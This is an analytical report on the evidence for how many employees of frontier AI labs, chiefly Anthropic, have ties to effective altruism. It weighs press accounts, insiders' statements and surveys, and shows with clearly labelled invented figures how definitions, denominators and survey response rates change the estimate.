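# How many staff at frontier AI labs have ties to effective altruism: the evidence

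## What counts as a tie to effective altruism, and whom to count

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then try to do it. It began among philosophers at Oxford in the late 2000s. Part of the movement later came to see advanced artificial intelligence as one of the most serious risks to humanity, and many of its members went to work at the frontier labs. These are the companies that train the most capable AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

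Nobody appears to have published a census of how many lab employees have ties to effective altruism today. The available evidence is partial and comes from press accounts, surveys, forum profiles, conference registrations, giving pledges, share donations and work histories. Each source captures a different kind of tie among a different group of people, so counting them requires first defining "tie".

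### The movement and its institutions

In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which runs what is now the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named for the hours in a working life, followed in 2011 and advises people on careers that do a lot of good. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill emailed the 80,000 Hours team in October 2011 to ask for a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". The term then in use was "do-gooder", which MacAskill thought was bad marketing.

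The two staffs started out looking for a word for a kind of person. They chose "effective altruism" and used it to name a new umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and the EA Global conferences. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* now defines the term as an activity: working out how to do the most good with limited resources, then acting on what one finds. Ties to effective altruism are hard to count because an activity has no membership list.

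*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists four principles: paying attention to how much more some actions achieve than others, being impartial between people near and far, being willing to change one's mind, and accepting that helping in one way means not helping in another. In practice, adherents look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. This has led some to malaria nets, some to factory farming or pandemics, and some to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when the systems match or surpass human abilities.

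The argument for focusing on AI is roughly that the labs are trying to build systems as good as people at every task. If they succeed, the change could rival the Industrial Revolution, and in the worst case humans could lose control of the systems. Losing control would also affect everyone born later, which matters greatly to "longtermists", the people in and around EA who treat improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. The field is also small. According to the same introduction, there are a few thousand alignment researchers, while hundreds of thousands of people or more work on making AI more powerful. For someone who accepts all this, a job on a lab's safety team is an obvious way to do good. Forlini (2026) gives the same explanation for why so many adherents gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's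 AI villain*.

Effective altruism's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which started with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient Giving was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017 it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites as an example of EA's influence on the field.

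### How the label became costly

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known effective altruist in business until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Nonprofits lost grants promised by the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, and some faced demands to return money they had already received. The Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that engagement with the centre's programmes declined moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025.

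Hostility from the US government has also hurt the label. In September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind the movement dangerous. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, writes that the administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy. But Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, cites polling in which most people familiar with EA's tenets support it.

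A lab employee who happily called herself an effective altruist in 2021 has since had good reasons to drop the label, even if her beliefs, giving and friends haven't changed. A fall after 2022 in the number of people using the label therefore includes both people who left the movement and people who stopped talking about it, and we can't tell them apart from the label alone.

### Two neighbouring communities

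Press coverage often treats EA and the AI safety community, meaning the people who work to reduce severe risks from AI, as one group. The two overlap heavily and share a history. In the discussion under Tom Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), one commenter said that AI safety "grew up inside EA", whereas global health and animal welfare existed before EA and independently of it. The commenter expected AI safety to form its own ecosystem in time. Barnes called it an open question whether EA should keep growing the AI safety field or become distinct from it, but leaned, with much uncertainty, towards letting the two grow separately.

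Another commenter in that discussion wrote that many supposedly "EA" safety people do not accept the movement's distinctive commitments, such as choosing among causes purely by where effort achieves most. The commenter said they are worried about a near-term threat to human life, which requires no philosophy of charity. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers effective altruists and alignment researchers as two populations, and the effective altruists in the sample generally rated AI risk as a less promising cause than some others. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) also distinguishes the two groups, describing most of Anthropic's first employees as coming from the AI safety community and many as also coming from EA.

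The rationalist community is a third group, which formed around the website LessWrong and its interest in clear thinking, probability and the dangers of AI. Julia Wise's *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* (2025) gives a rough measure of its overlap with effective altruism, citing the 2024 LessWrong survey, in which a quarter of respondents identified as effective altruists. Wise, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, adds that the two communities have almost no overlap in some cities but a lot in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there, so the survey is a poor guide to what share of the rationalists on their staff are effective altruists.

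A safety researcher might read LessWrong, fear that AI could kill everyone, and have spent two years at a nonprofit on a Coefficient Giving grant, but never have given to a malaria charity or called herself an effective altruist. A journalist could reasonably count her as tied to effective altruism, and she could just as reasonably object.

### Five kinds of connection

An "EA connection" can mean any documented tie to the movement. Five kinds recur in the evidence, and they run from narrow to broad.

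The narrowest definition of a tie counts only people who call themselves effective altruists. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, did so in a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". This definition produces few false positives because it relies on how people describe themselves. However, it misses people who share the movement's aims but dislike the term, and a statement can go out of date.

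Signing the 10% Pledge leaves a public record. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* reports 11,028 lifetime pledgers and lists members by name. The pledge is a commitment, though not a legally binding one. The signers include people who do not call themselves effective altruists, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has signed publicly. The five kinds of tie are therefore not nested, and a person can have a broader tie without a narrower one, or the reverse.

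People who take part in EA events or forums vary widely in how involved they are. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* puts about 58,000 people in the loosest tier of engagement in 2025, including 11,419 who logged in to the EA Forum and 40,208 visitors who viewed at least three pages of an introductory website. Attending a conference doesn't necessarily show a tie to EA either, because some people go to hire. Transformer found that three of the nearly 30 Anthropic employees who registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026 were recruiters.

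Whether someone has worked for an EA organisation or taken its money is a matter of record and often easy to check. For some people, this tie is about as strong as any. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, co-founded both Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement. The funding criterion is much broader. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the outlet that reported on Anthropic's EA ties, and has been the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security since 2016. Read literally, the definition would include Transformer's journalists and the center's epidemiologists, along with everyone on OpenAI's payroll while the 2017 grant lasted. A usable definition has to specify a personal grant or salary and list which organisations count.

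The broadest kind of tie is sharing the movement's ideas or moving in the same social circles. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". This is evidence about the company's culture, but it concerns a neighbouring community and gives no number. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant*, a critical newsletter piece, sorts the company's newly rich staff into open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the merely "EA-curious". It is hard to see what evidence could rule someone out of the last two groups. The definition in the movement's own introduction is equally broad. Anyone who applies the four principles in trying to help others counts as a participant, however little they give, so a lab could have thousands of effective altruists who have never heard of the Centre for Effective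 Altruism.

Supporters and critics of effective altruism both have reasons to define ties to it broadly, while employees who fear the label have reasons to define them narrowly. In *Defining effective altruism* (2019), MacAskill hoped that a precise definition would protect the concept from dilution and drift. However, he defined the project without specifying who belongs to it.

### Three choices behind any percentage

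The share of staff with ties to effective altruism depends on what counts as a tie, which group of staff is used as the denominator, and the date of the count. The group might be the whole company, its researchers, its safety and policy teams, or its leadership.

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for any real lab. A company has 5,000 employees, including 100 on its safety team. The table shows how many people have each kind of connection.

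| Kind of connection (invented figures) | Safety team of 100 | Whole company of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls themselves an effective altruist | 20 (20%) | 50 (1%) |
| Has signed the 10% Pledge | 25 (25%) | 90 (1.8%) |
| Takes part in EA events or forums | 40 (40%) | 200 (4%) |
| Has worked for an EA organisation or had its funding | 45 (45%) | 250 (5%) |
| Moves in the same circles or shares the ideas | 65 (65%) | 750 (15%) |

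Effective altruists make up 1% of this company, while nearly two thirds of its safety team have EA connections. The choice of which staff to count affects the result more than the choice of which connection to count. For the same label, the share is twenty times higher on the safety team than in the company as a whole. Leadership groups are even harder to summarise, because each person in a group of seven accounts for 14 percentage points.

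The date of a count also matters. If the company had 500 employees three years earlier, and 40 of them called themselves effective altruists, their share was 8%. Today's 50 are more people but only 1% of staff, so it would be accurate to report either that their number has grown or that their share has fallen. A study should also state whether it counts past ties, such as those of someone who ran a student EA group in 2016 and has ignored the movement since.

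### What a good measurement would need

Counting staff with ties to effective altruism first requires a full staff list, or a random sample from one, with each person's team and start date. Without it, the headcount is a guess and the people examined are whoever happened to be visible. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are part of much larger companies, so someone also has to decide which employees belong to the lab.

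The second is a stated definition, precise enough that two people working separately from the same records would classify each employee the same way. "Has signed the 10% Pledge" easily meets this standard, unlike "EA-aligned".

The third is a known rate of error in both directions: how many connected people the method misses, and how many unconnected people it wrongly includes. These rates can change the answer drastically. Let *H* be the headcount, *N* the true number of connected staff, *s* the fraction of connected staff that the method catches, and *f* the fraction of unconnected staff that it flags by mistake. The number flagged, *C*, is then

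*C* = *sN* + *f*(*H* − *N*), which gives *N* = (*C* − *fH*) / (*s* − *f*).

Imperfect searches can also distort the count. At the same invented company of 5,000, a search of online profiles might flag 150 people and catch half of those with a real connection. If the search makes no false matches, the true number of connected employees is 300. If it wrongly flags 1% of the unconnected employees, the true number is about 204, and at 2% it is about 104. Because there are so many unconnected employees, a small error rate among them can produce most of the names on the list.

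A source that rarely adds false names is therefore useful even if it misses many people. Apart from the occasional namesake, everyone on the public list of pledgers did sign, so the number of lab employees on that list is a lower bound on the number of pledgers on the staff. How far the true number exceeds that bound depends on *s*, and the only direct way to learn *s* is to survey a random sample of employees who trust that their answers will stay private.

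## What journalists, insiders and the companies have said

Most of what the public knows about effective altruists at the labs comes from journalists, who have described the numbers with words such as "many" and "most". They do not appear to have published a percentage for any lab. Their descriptions are still somewhat useful if readers note which employees and years each journalist meant, and how the journalist knew.

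### Press accounts from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported from inside Anthropic that many of the company's early hires were effective altruists and that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there. In *Machine Gods*, a radio segment about Anthropic's early days, Roose and Newton (2026) recall fewer than 200 people in a cramped office who obsessed over AI safety and treated business as an afterthought.

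"Many" out of 200 could mean 30 people or 120. It is also unclear which of the five kinds of connection Roose meant.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reporters looking for a motive noticed that two of the four directors who had voted him out had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. These ties were well documented, but both women were board members rather than staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. The letter is not a reliable measure of how few effective altruists worked there, because people signed for all sorts of reasons. One signatory was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had himself voted to remove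 Altman.

People still dispute whether effective altruism had much to do with the dismissal. In a 2025 discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter called the EA explanation false, since the board accused Altman of dishonesty and needed the vote of Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known connection to EA or AI safety. Another replied that by the time Sutskever changed sides, everyone involved was treating the fight as a referendum on EA and AI safety. Either way, the episode gave OpenAI's staff a reason to keep quiet about any ties to EA.

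Steven Levy's 2025 profile of Anthropic for Wired discussed early hires and then the company's then-current staff. Levy noted that Holden Karnofsky had joined that January and wrote that "many others" also remained engaged with effective altruism. "Engaged" suggests taking part in the movement, which is a stronger claim than having once belonged to it. Levy's evidence was a remark by Amanda Askell, an early employee, who said she had met effective altruists at the company but played down their importance.

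Coverage increased in autumn 2026 as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. By late October the journalist Kelsey Piper had published an account from inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this and several other pieces in a long argument about whether Anthropic lives up to what it says about safety. On 5 November the New York Times published an investigation of Dario Amodei that, according to Shultz, traced his involvement in effective altruism back to 2008. The newspaper also reported that other co-founders had shown a strong interest in the movement when they shared a house in San Francisco. This reporting is detailed but covers only a handful of people at the top.

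Nolan made the broadest claim about staff in Fortune on 28 November, writing that "most" of Anthropic's early employees came from AI safety and "many" from effective altruism. "Most" means more than half, but Nolan used it for the neighbouring AI safety community, not for effective altruism. Nolan gave no source for either claim. The article cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company, but for a different point, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The claims about early employees may well be right, since they match what Roose wrote in 2023, but they could also be based on it.

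The firmest claims in all these accounts are about the early staff, who are now a small part of the company. Even if 200 early employees had all been effective altruists and none had left, they would make up at most 4% of the 5,000 or more people who work at Anthropic today. Any higher share would have to include later hires, about whom the press has said much less.

The articles mostly name the same half-dozen people, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Levy's profile, Transformer's report and Shultz's newsletter all mention Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, usually alongside her brother's early interest in GiveWell. Ben Mann's blog post and Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill also come up repeatedly. The coverage is overwhelmingly about Anthropic. Apart from the coverage of OpenAI's board, articles rarely mention staff at other labs, and Transformer's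 tally of conference registrations is a rare case of a reporter comparing the labs.

### Statements from inside

Anthropic's leaders have mostly talked about themselves when asked about the movement. In a 2023 podcast interview, which Shultz recounts, Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Shultz adds that the New York Times investigation found a guest post Amodei wrote for GiveWell in 2010, about choosing between a group that fought tuberculosis in adults and one that vaccinated children. Amodei had $10,000 to give and tried to weigh an adult's death against an infant's, which is a clear example of the movement's style of reasoning.

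Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, went further in Levy's profile, saying she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Critics soon found the website for her 2017 wedding to Karnofsky, which described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism".

Askell's remark in the same profile is the one that bears on the staff. She said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". That could be true whether she had met ten or five hundred, since a company can employ many effective altruists without making effective altruism part of what it stands for. A reader would still come away thinking the number was small, and people later objected to that impression more than to any false statement.

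Karnofsky's remark points the other way. He led Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. The new version recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Discussing it on LessWrong, as Transformer reports, Karnofsky wrote that "a lot of our employees" had social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. The remark is more credible than most because he was pointing out a conflict of interest, which was awkward for his employer. But it supports only the broadest kind of EA connection.

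Two other insiders have written about joining Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he left the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He clearly worked for an EA organisation. His subtitle describes the people he is writing about as "AI-safety-focused", which may be more accurate than calling them effective altruists, or may just be the term he is more comfortable with. Carlsmith spoke only for himself, but he says he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Most companies would expect at least that, so a lab may have reviewed anything a current employee publishes about it.

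Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, describes Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. A recruiter asked him whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had pledged. Vendrov found the question ambiguous. If recruiters asked every candidate, applicants would have learned something about the company from it, and it might have attracted people who already gave. He cautions that he wrote down very little at the time, held a junior role, and remembers the emotionally intense moments best. He adds that Anthropic is now a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets" and that he has very little idea what happens there as a whole.

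Anthropic avoids the subject in its official statements. When Nolan asked about the culture clash, a spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center". The reply did not mention effective altruism, which was named in the article's headline.

### The argument over Anthropic's candour

Levy's profile set off the most detailed public argument about how close Anthropic is to effective altruism. Soon after it appeared, an EA Forum user accused the company of not being candid about its ties, in a post that drew 88 comments.

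The writer listed evidence of a close connection between Anthropic and effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the 10% Pledge, and Askell the 67th. Amodei had shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, had been early investors in Anthropic. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to exercise significant control over the company, at the time included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell. The writer added that many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations.

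The list is impressive as a history of the company but weaker as evidence about staff, because it includes investors and trustees, who are not employees. Excluding them leaves a few senior people and the line about "many early and senior employees", for which the post gave no count. That line also combines self-identification with past employment, and the two can give very different totals.

The writer argued that it was fine for the Amodeis not to identify with effective altruism, but misleading to suggest that there were no strong ties. In the writer's view, they could instead have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles.

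The most careful defence of the company relied on this same distinction. It came from a commenter who thought the two sides meant different things by "effective altruism". On this view, Daniela Amodei and Askell were honest in distancing themselves from a particular social community, and had never denied wanting to do good and caring about others. The commenter added that the pledges on the list were more than ten years old, from a time when the movement was very different, and that at least one other early signatory had publicly lost patience with it. The commenter also argued that taking money from effective altruists doesn't make a company part of the movement, just as a charity doesn't become Catholic by taking donations from Catholics. The commenter admitted not knowing what percentage of Anthropic's employees consider themselves part of the EA community.

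The writer replied that the literal truth of Askell's words didn't matter, because somebody who knew nothing about Anthropic would read them and picture a company like Google, where one might run into the occasional effective altruist in the cafeteria. Another person wrote that people may change what they identify as, but that the clumsy attempt to play down a past association was shady. A second objected that the claim not to be an expert was hard to believe from someone married to a founder of two of the movement's best-known institutions. A third answered that nobody should assume people are experts in what their spouses do.

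Some commenters thought the charge rested on too little evidence. The two quotations total 44 words, a journalist chose which words to print, and a slightly odd sentence in an interview is poor evidence of a communications strategy. Another commenter said that a company that happens to be full of Mormons is different from one that calls itself a Mormon company, and that executives have good reason to avoid making the first sound like the second. I find this the most useful comparison in the thread because it separates how many effective altruists a company employs from how the company describes itself. Askell denied that Anthropic is an EA company, which leaves open how many effective altruists work there.

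The most informative comment about the staff came from an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist and knows "many other employees who do". The employee considers the company far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though far less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee also called the quotations in Wired misleading when taken in isolation, and sympathised with anyone whose old statements a journalist has searched for hypocrisy. "Many" here refers to people who call themselves effective altruists, the narrowest kind of connection, and the employee is in a position to know some of them. But the comment reflects one person's acquaintances, and an effective altruist at a large company will meet the other effective altruists and has little reason to notice how many colleagues have no interest in the subject.

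### Whom reporters meet, and who gains from a large or small number

Reporters may also meet an unrepresentative group of staff. They go to Anthropic to write about the dangers of AI or the strangeness of its models, so they ask for the people who work on those things. For *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus visited the company for the New Yorker to watch researchers study Claude's artificial neurons and run it through psychology experiments. That focus suited the story, but it leads away from sales staff and the people who keep the data centres running. If safety researchers are much likelier than other staff to have EA connections, a writer who spends a week with them will honestly report that "many" staff have such connections, even though that is not true of the company as a whole.

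Dissenters are over-represented too. Nolan's article draws on former employees and quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Reporters hear more from people who leave over a principle, who are easy to find and willing to talk, than from contented employees, who have no reason to contact them. Only Jasmine Sun's opinion essay in the New York Times has a wider base, as she spoke with dozens of employees. Sun found, as Shultz quotes her, that employees discussing the listing talked most about where to donate the newly valuable stock. But dozens of people are still only about 1% of the company, and an interest in giving money away is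 not by itself a tie to effective altruism.

The companies have reason to make the number sound small, now that the label has become a liability. Individuals have their own reasons to play down their ties. In the Forum discussion, somebody who hires for EA organisations wrote that a fair number of candidates for leadership posts had declined because they did not want strangers scrutinising their personal lives on the site. Others argued that few people outside the movement care about it, and that evasive answers make the connection look worse than it is. If they are right, executives have misjudged their own interest, but their statements are still no more informative.

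Critics have the opposite incentive, and the stock market listing prompted several of them to write. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, writes that being an effective altruist "is not compulsory at Anthropic — but it probably helps". Her evidence that it helps is the movement's historical ties to several of Anthropic's bosses and Vendrov's memory of the recruiter's question. Vendrov was recalling a single conversation from the company's early days and, as Stock mentions, resigned before receiving any shares. Shultz, in a newsletter piece published the same day, treats the staff's charitable giving as a sign of allegiance to the movement. Neither tries to count the effective altruists on staff. Both are writing about what the company's new wealth will do to the world, and their argument is stronger if a great many of the newly rich belong to one movement.

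Effective altruists themselves can gain from a large number. One commenter on the Forum complained that people take staff and funding from the movement's "commons" without admitting that they benefited, which leaves it short of support. Another guessed that EA-aligned holdings of Anthropic stock might be worth between $5 billion and $30 billion or more. A third replied that hoping for that much money is a conflict of interest, since people who expect allies at a company to pay for their causes may criticize it less. They may also overestimate how many allies they have there.

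One way to weigh these statements is to ask how likely each would have been if the truth were different. A commenter on the Forum wrote that executives of companies worth tens of billions of dollars are doing public relations nearly 100% of the time when they speak. If that is so, Daniela Amodei would have distanced herself from the movement whether 2% or 20% of her staff belonged to it, and her answer should hardly change anyone's estimate. The same goes for a hostile columnist who would have written the piece either way. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as Karnofsky's remark about conflicts of interest and the Anthropic employee's contradiction of the company's line. Both suggest that people with EA connections, broadly defined, are a visible presence at Anthropic. But they fit a share of 3% about as well as one of 15%, since 3% of 5,000 people is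 150, and almost anyone would call 150 colleagues "many".

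## Surveys of effective altruists and of alignment researchers

The simplest way to estimate how many of a lab's employees consider themselves effective altruists would be to ask a random sample of them, but no such survey appears to be public. Researchers have surveyed people in and around the labs on other subjects. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) collected AI workers' accounts of how they fared at work, including 67 from Google DeepMind, enough to give the company its own score. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar AI experts were with ideas from AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed safety and ethics researchers and recorded their fields and years of experience.

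The relevant surveys covered effective altruists or alignment researchers, wherever they worked. Estimating the share of any lab's staff with ties to effective altruism from these results takes several steps, one of which depends on a number that nobody knows well.

### The EA Survey

The largest of these is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every couple of years. Anyone in the movement can fill it in. The latest full wave with published results dates from late 2024 and had 2,078 respondents. The survey recruits partly through the movement's own groups. In the discussion under *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), a local organiser planning how to get members to take part asked when the survey would close.

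The median respondent was 31, and about 57% worked full time. Rethink Priorities also asked about people's main strategy for doing good through their careers. Research came first, at 18.5%, followed by "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), at 15%. Neither category distinguishes lab staff from people in other jobs. Research would presumably include both a safety researcher at Anthropic and a malaria scientist, and earning to give might include a banker as well as an OpenAI engineer who donates half her salary. The published results do not break respondents down by employer. An earlier Rethink Charity analysis of the 2019 survey looked more closely at careers but concentrated on jobs at EA organisations.

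Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents in 2024 rated the risks from AI as a top or near-top priority, and that the most engaged respondents rated them higher than the rest did. That gives the labs a large pool of interested people to hire from. These figures don't show how many the labs hired, since someone who fears AI might equally work for a government or a nonprofit, or refuse on principle to work for a company that builds it.

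### Open Philanthropy's survey of longtermists

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed a narrower group between September and November 2020. Most of the 217 respondents were doing, or interested in, work meant to improve the long-term future, which includes much of AI safety. Eli Rose, who ran the project, wanted to learn what had drawn them to this work so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

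Open Philanthropy ran the survey by invitation only. Its staff and advisers chose people they knew and thought likely to do a great deal of good in their careers, favouring those who had entered the field fairly recently. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many suitable people because its advisers misjudged them or didn't know them. The survey also mostly missed people who had considered this kind of work and decided against it.

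Open Philanthropy copied its question about engagement with effective altruism word for word from the EA Survey. Its respondents reported much more engagement than the EA Survey's did, and Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to how it had chosen them. It would therefore be circular to use this sample as evidence that people who work on AI safety tend to be committed effective altruists.

Rose asked respondents which organisations, writings and groups had most increased the good they expected to do. 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism were among the strongest influences, and OpenAI came in a second tier with the website LessWrong. So in 2020 some people in this circle credited a frontier lab with helping them into the work. Rose also thought people of this type were so rare that 217 was a substantial fraction of them. If that is right, the labs of the time, which did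 not yet include Anthropic, were recruiting from a pool of hundreds. However, the figure leaves out people who had joined the field long before.

### From effective altruists at labs to lab staff who are effective altruists

Suppose Rethink Priorities did publish its respondents' employers. The result would be the share of effective altruists who work at a lab, whereas the question here is what share of the lab's staff are effective altruists. The two can be far apart. If there were 8,000 effective altruists in the world and 200 of them worked at one company, 2.5% of the movement would work there. Those 200 would be 40% of the staff if the company employed 500 people, and 4% if it employed 5,000. (These figures are invented.)

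To convert one share into the other, start with *C*, the number of respondents who work at the lab. Divide by *s*, the fraction of the lab's effective altruists who took the survey, to estimate how many there are in total. Then divide by the headcount, *H*:

share of staff = *C* / (*s* × *H*).

This is the earlier formula for imperfect searches with false matches set to zero, which is reasonable when people describe themselves. *C* is a simple count and a company knows its own *H*, but *s* is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of effective altruists to check the respondents against.

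The best attempt to estimate the number of effective altruists is several years old. Moss (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, compared the survey with other records of the movement and concluded that it had reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists and a smaller fraction of the others. That implied about 2,315 highly engaged people and 6,500 active ones (90% interval 4,700 to 10,000).

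David Denkenberger proposed a much lower response rate of 19%, because Giving What We Can had about 4,400 members at the time and 843 people in the 2018 survey said they belonged to it. If 19% of the whole movement took the survey, the movement would have had around 13,000 people. Rethink Priorities doubted this inference, since many people who sign the pledge probably take no part in the movement and may not identify with it.

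That objection is sound if the aim is to count self-identified effective altruists. But the 19% rate is more relevant for counting pledgers, because it comes from pledgers. Dividing a count of one kind of connection by the response rate for another gives a meaningless number.

The response rate also seems to vary widely between waves. The question about gender, which most respondents answer, received 1,621 answers in 2020, 3,245 in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024. The movement grew and then had a setback in those years, but it is unlikely to have doubled and then lost two fifths of its members. Much of the swing must come from changes in the response rate, so the 40% rate from 2019 may be far from the rate in 2024.

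The next table shows how this uncertainty affects the answer. It assumes a lab with 5,000 employees, 40 of whom took the survey. Both numbers are invented. The 40% and 19% rates are the two estimates above, and the others are for comparison.

| Response rate | Estimated effective altruists at the lab | Share of 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 133 | 2.7% |
| 19% | 211 | 4.2% |
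| 10% | 400 | 8.0% |

The same 40 respondents could imply a total of 2% or 8% of the company's staff, depending on the response rate. Chance variation in who replied matters much less, and would move the estimate of 100 people by about 24 in either direction if the response rate were 40%.

Using a single response rate for everyone is also too simple, because *EA Survey 2020* notes that people who are less engaged with the movement are less likely to take the survey. Suppose that 30 of the 40 respondents are highly engaged, from a group with a 40% response rate, and the other 10 are less engaged, from a group with a 10% response rate. The first group would then have 75 employees and the second 100. The total would be 175 effective altruists, or 3.5% of the company's staff, and most of them would be less engaged.

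Lab employees may also respond to surveys at a different rate from other effective altruists. They are busy, and some will not want to name both their employer and the movement on the same form. If they respond less often, using the response rate estimated for the whole movement will give too low a figure for the labs. The headcount also has to date from the same month as the survey.

Running the calculation backwards is more informative, because it doesn't require a count of respondents at labs. If effective altruists made up 20% of a company with 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them would work there. That is 15% of the 6,500 active effective altruists Moss estimated worldwide. In the 2024 survey, 28.7% of respondents gave full-time work on an important cause as their main way of doing good. If that share holds for all 6,500, the company would need to employ the equivalent of more than half of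 the people in this group, which also has to staff the movement's charities, research institutes and animal welfare campaigns.

If the movement has doubled since 2019, 1,000 people would be about 8% of it, which is more plausible but still a lot for one employer. A 2% share of the company's staff would be only 100 people. The movement's size therefore makes very high shares of a large company implausible, at least for people who are active in it. A small company could still have a high share. When Anthropic had fewer than 200 staff, a fifth of them would have been at most 40 people, well under 1% of the movement, so reporters who met "many" effective altruists there in 2023 could easily have been right. The movement's size also doesn't limit how many staff have the broadest kind of connection, because the 6,500 figure excludes people who merely share the ideas or the social circle.

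### Surveys of alignment researchers

Surveying alignment researchers avoids part of this problem, because it starts with people who do a job the labs hire for. In 2024 AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, ran separate surveys for alignment researchers and effective altruists. About 125 people completed the first and 250 the second.

Respondents to the alignment survey who named their employers came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the others were nonprofits, universities and training programmes. AE Studio reports only that each organisation had at least one respondent, so the sample could include three lab employees or 50. Google DeepMind is not among the organisations listed, but some of its staff may have taken part without naming their employer.

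AE Studio asked people in each survey how engaged they were with that survey's own community. The published results don't show how many of the alignment researchers were also effective altruists, which is the figure needed here. The survey of effective altruists doesn't provide it either, because it was only for people who did no technical alignment work. Effective altruists who did such work were meant to take the alignment survey instead.

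Excluding technical alignment researchers may also help explain why the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated AI risk below some other causes. Rethink Priorities objected that in its own, larger samples, the most engaged effective altruists gave AI high priority. The two sides disagreed about the wording of the questions and what counts as being engaged. But a sample without these researchers leaves out many of the effective altruists most likely to put AI first, who are also the most likely to work at a lab.

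Effective altruists surveyed by AE Studio predicted that their community would give AI risk an average of 4.43 for promise on a five-point scale, but the actual average was 3.84. Lab employees may similarly misjudge how many of their colleagues belong to the movement, and most of what insiders have said publicly about the labs rests on such impressions.

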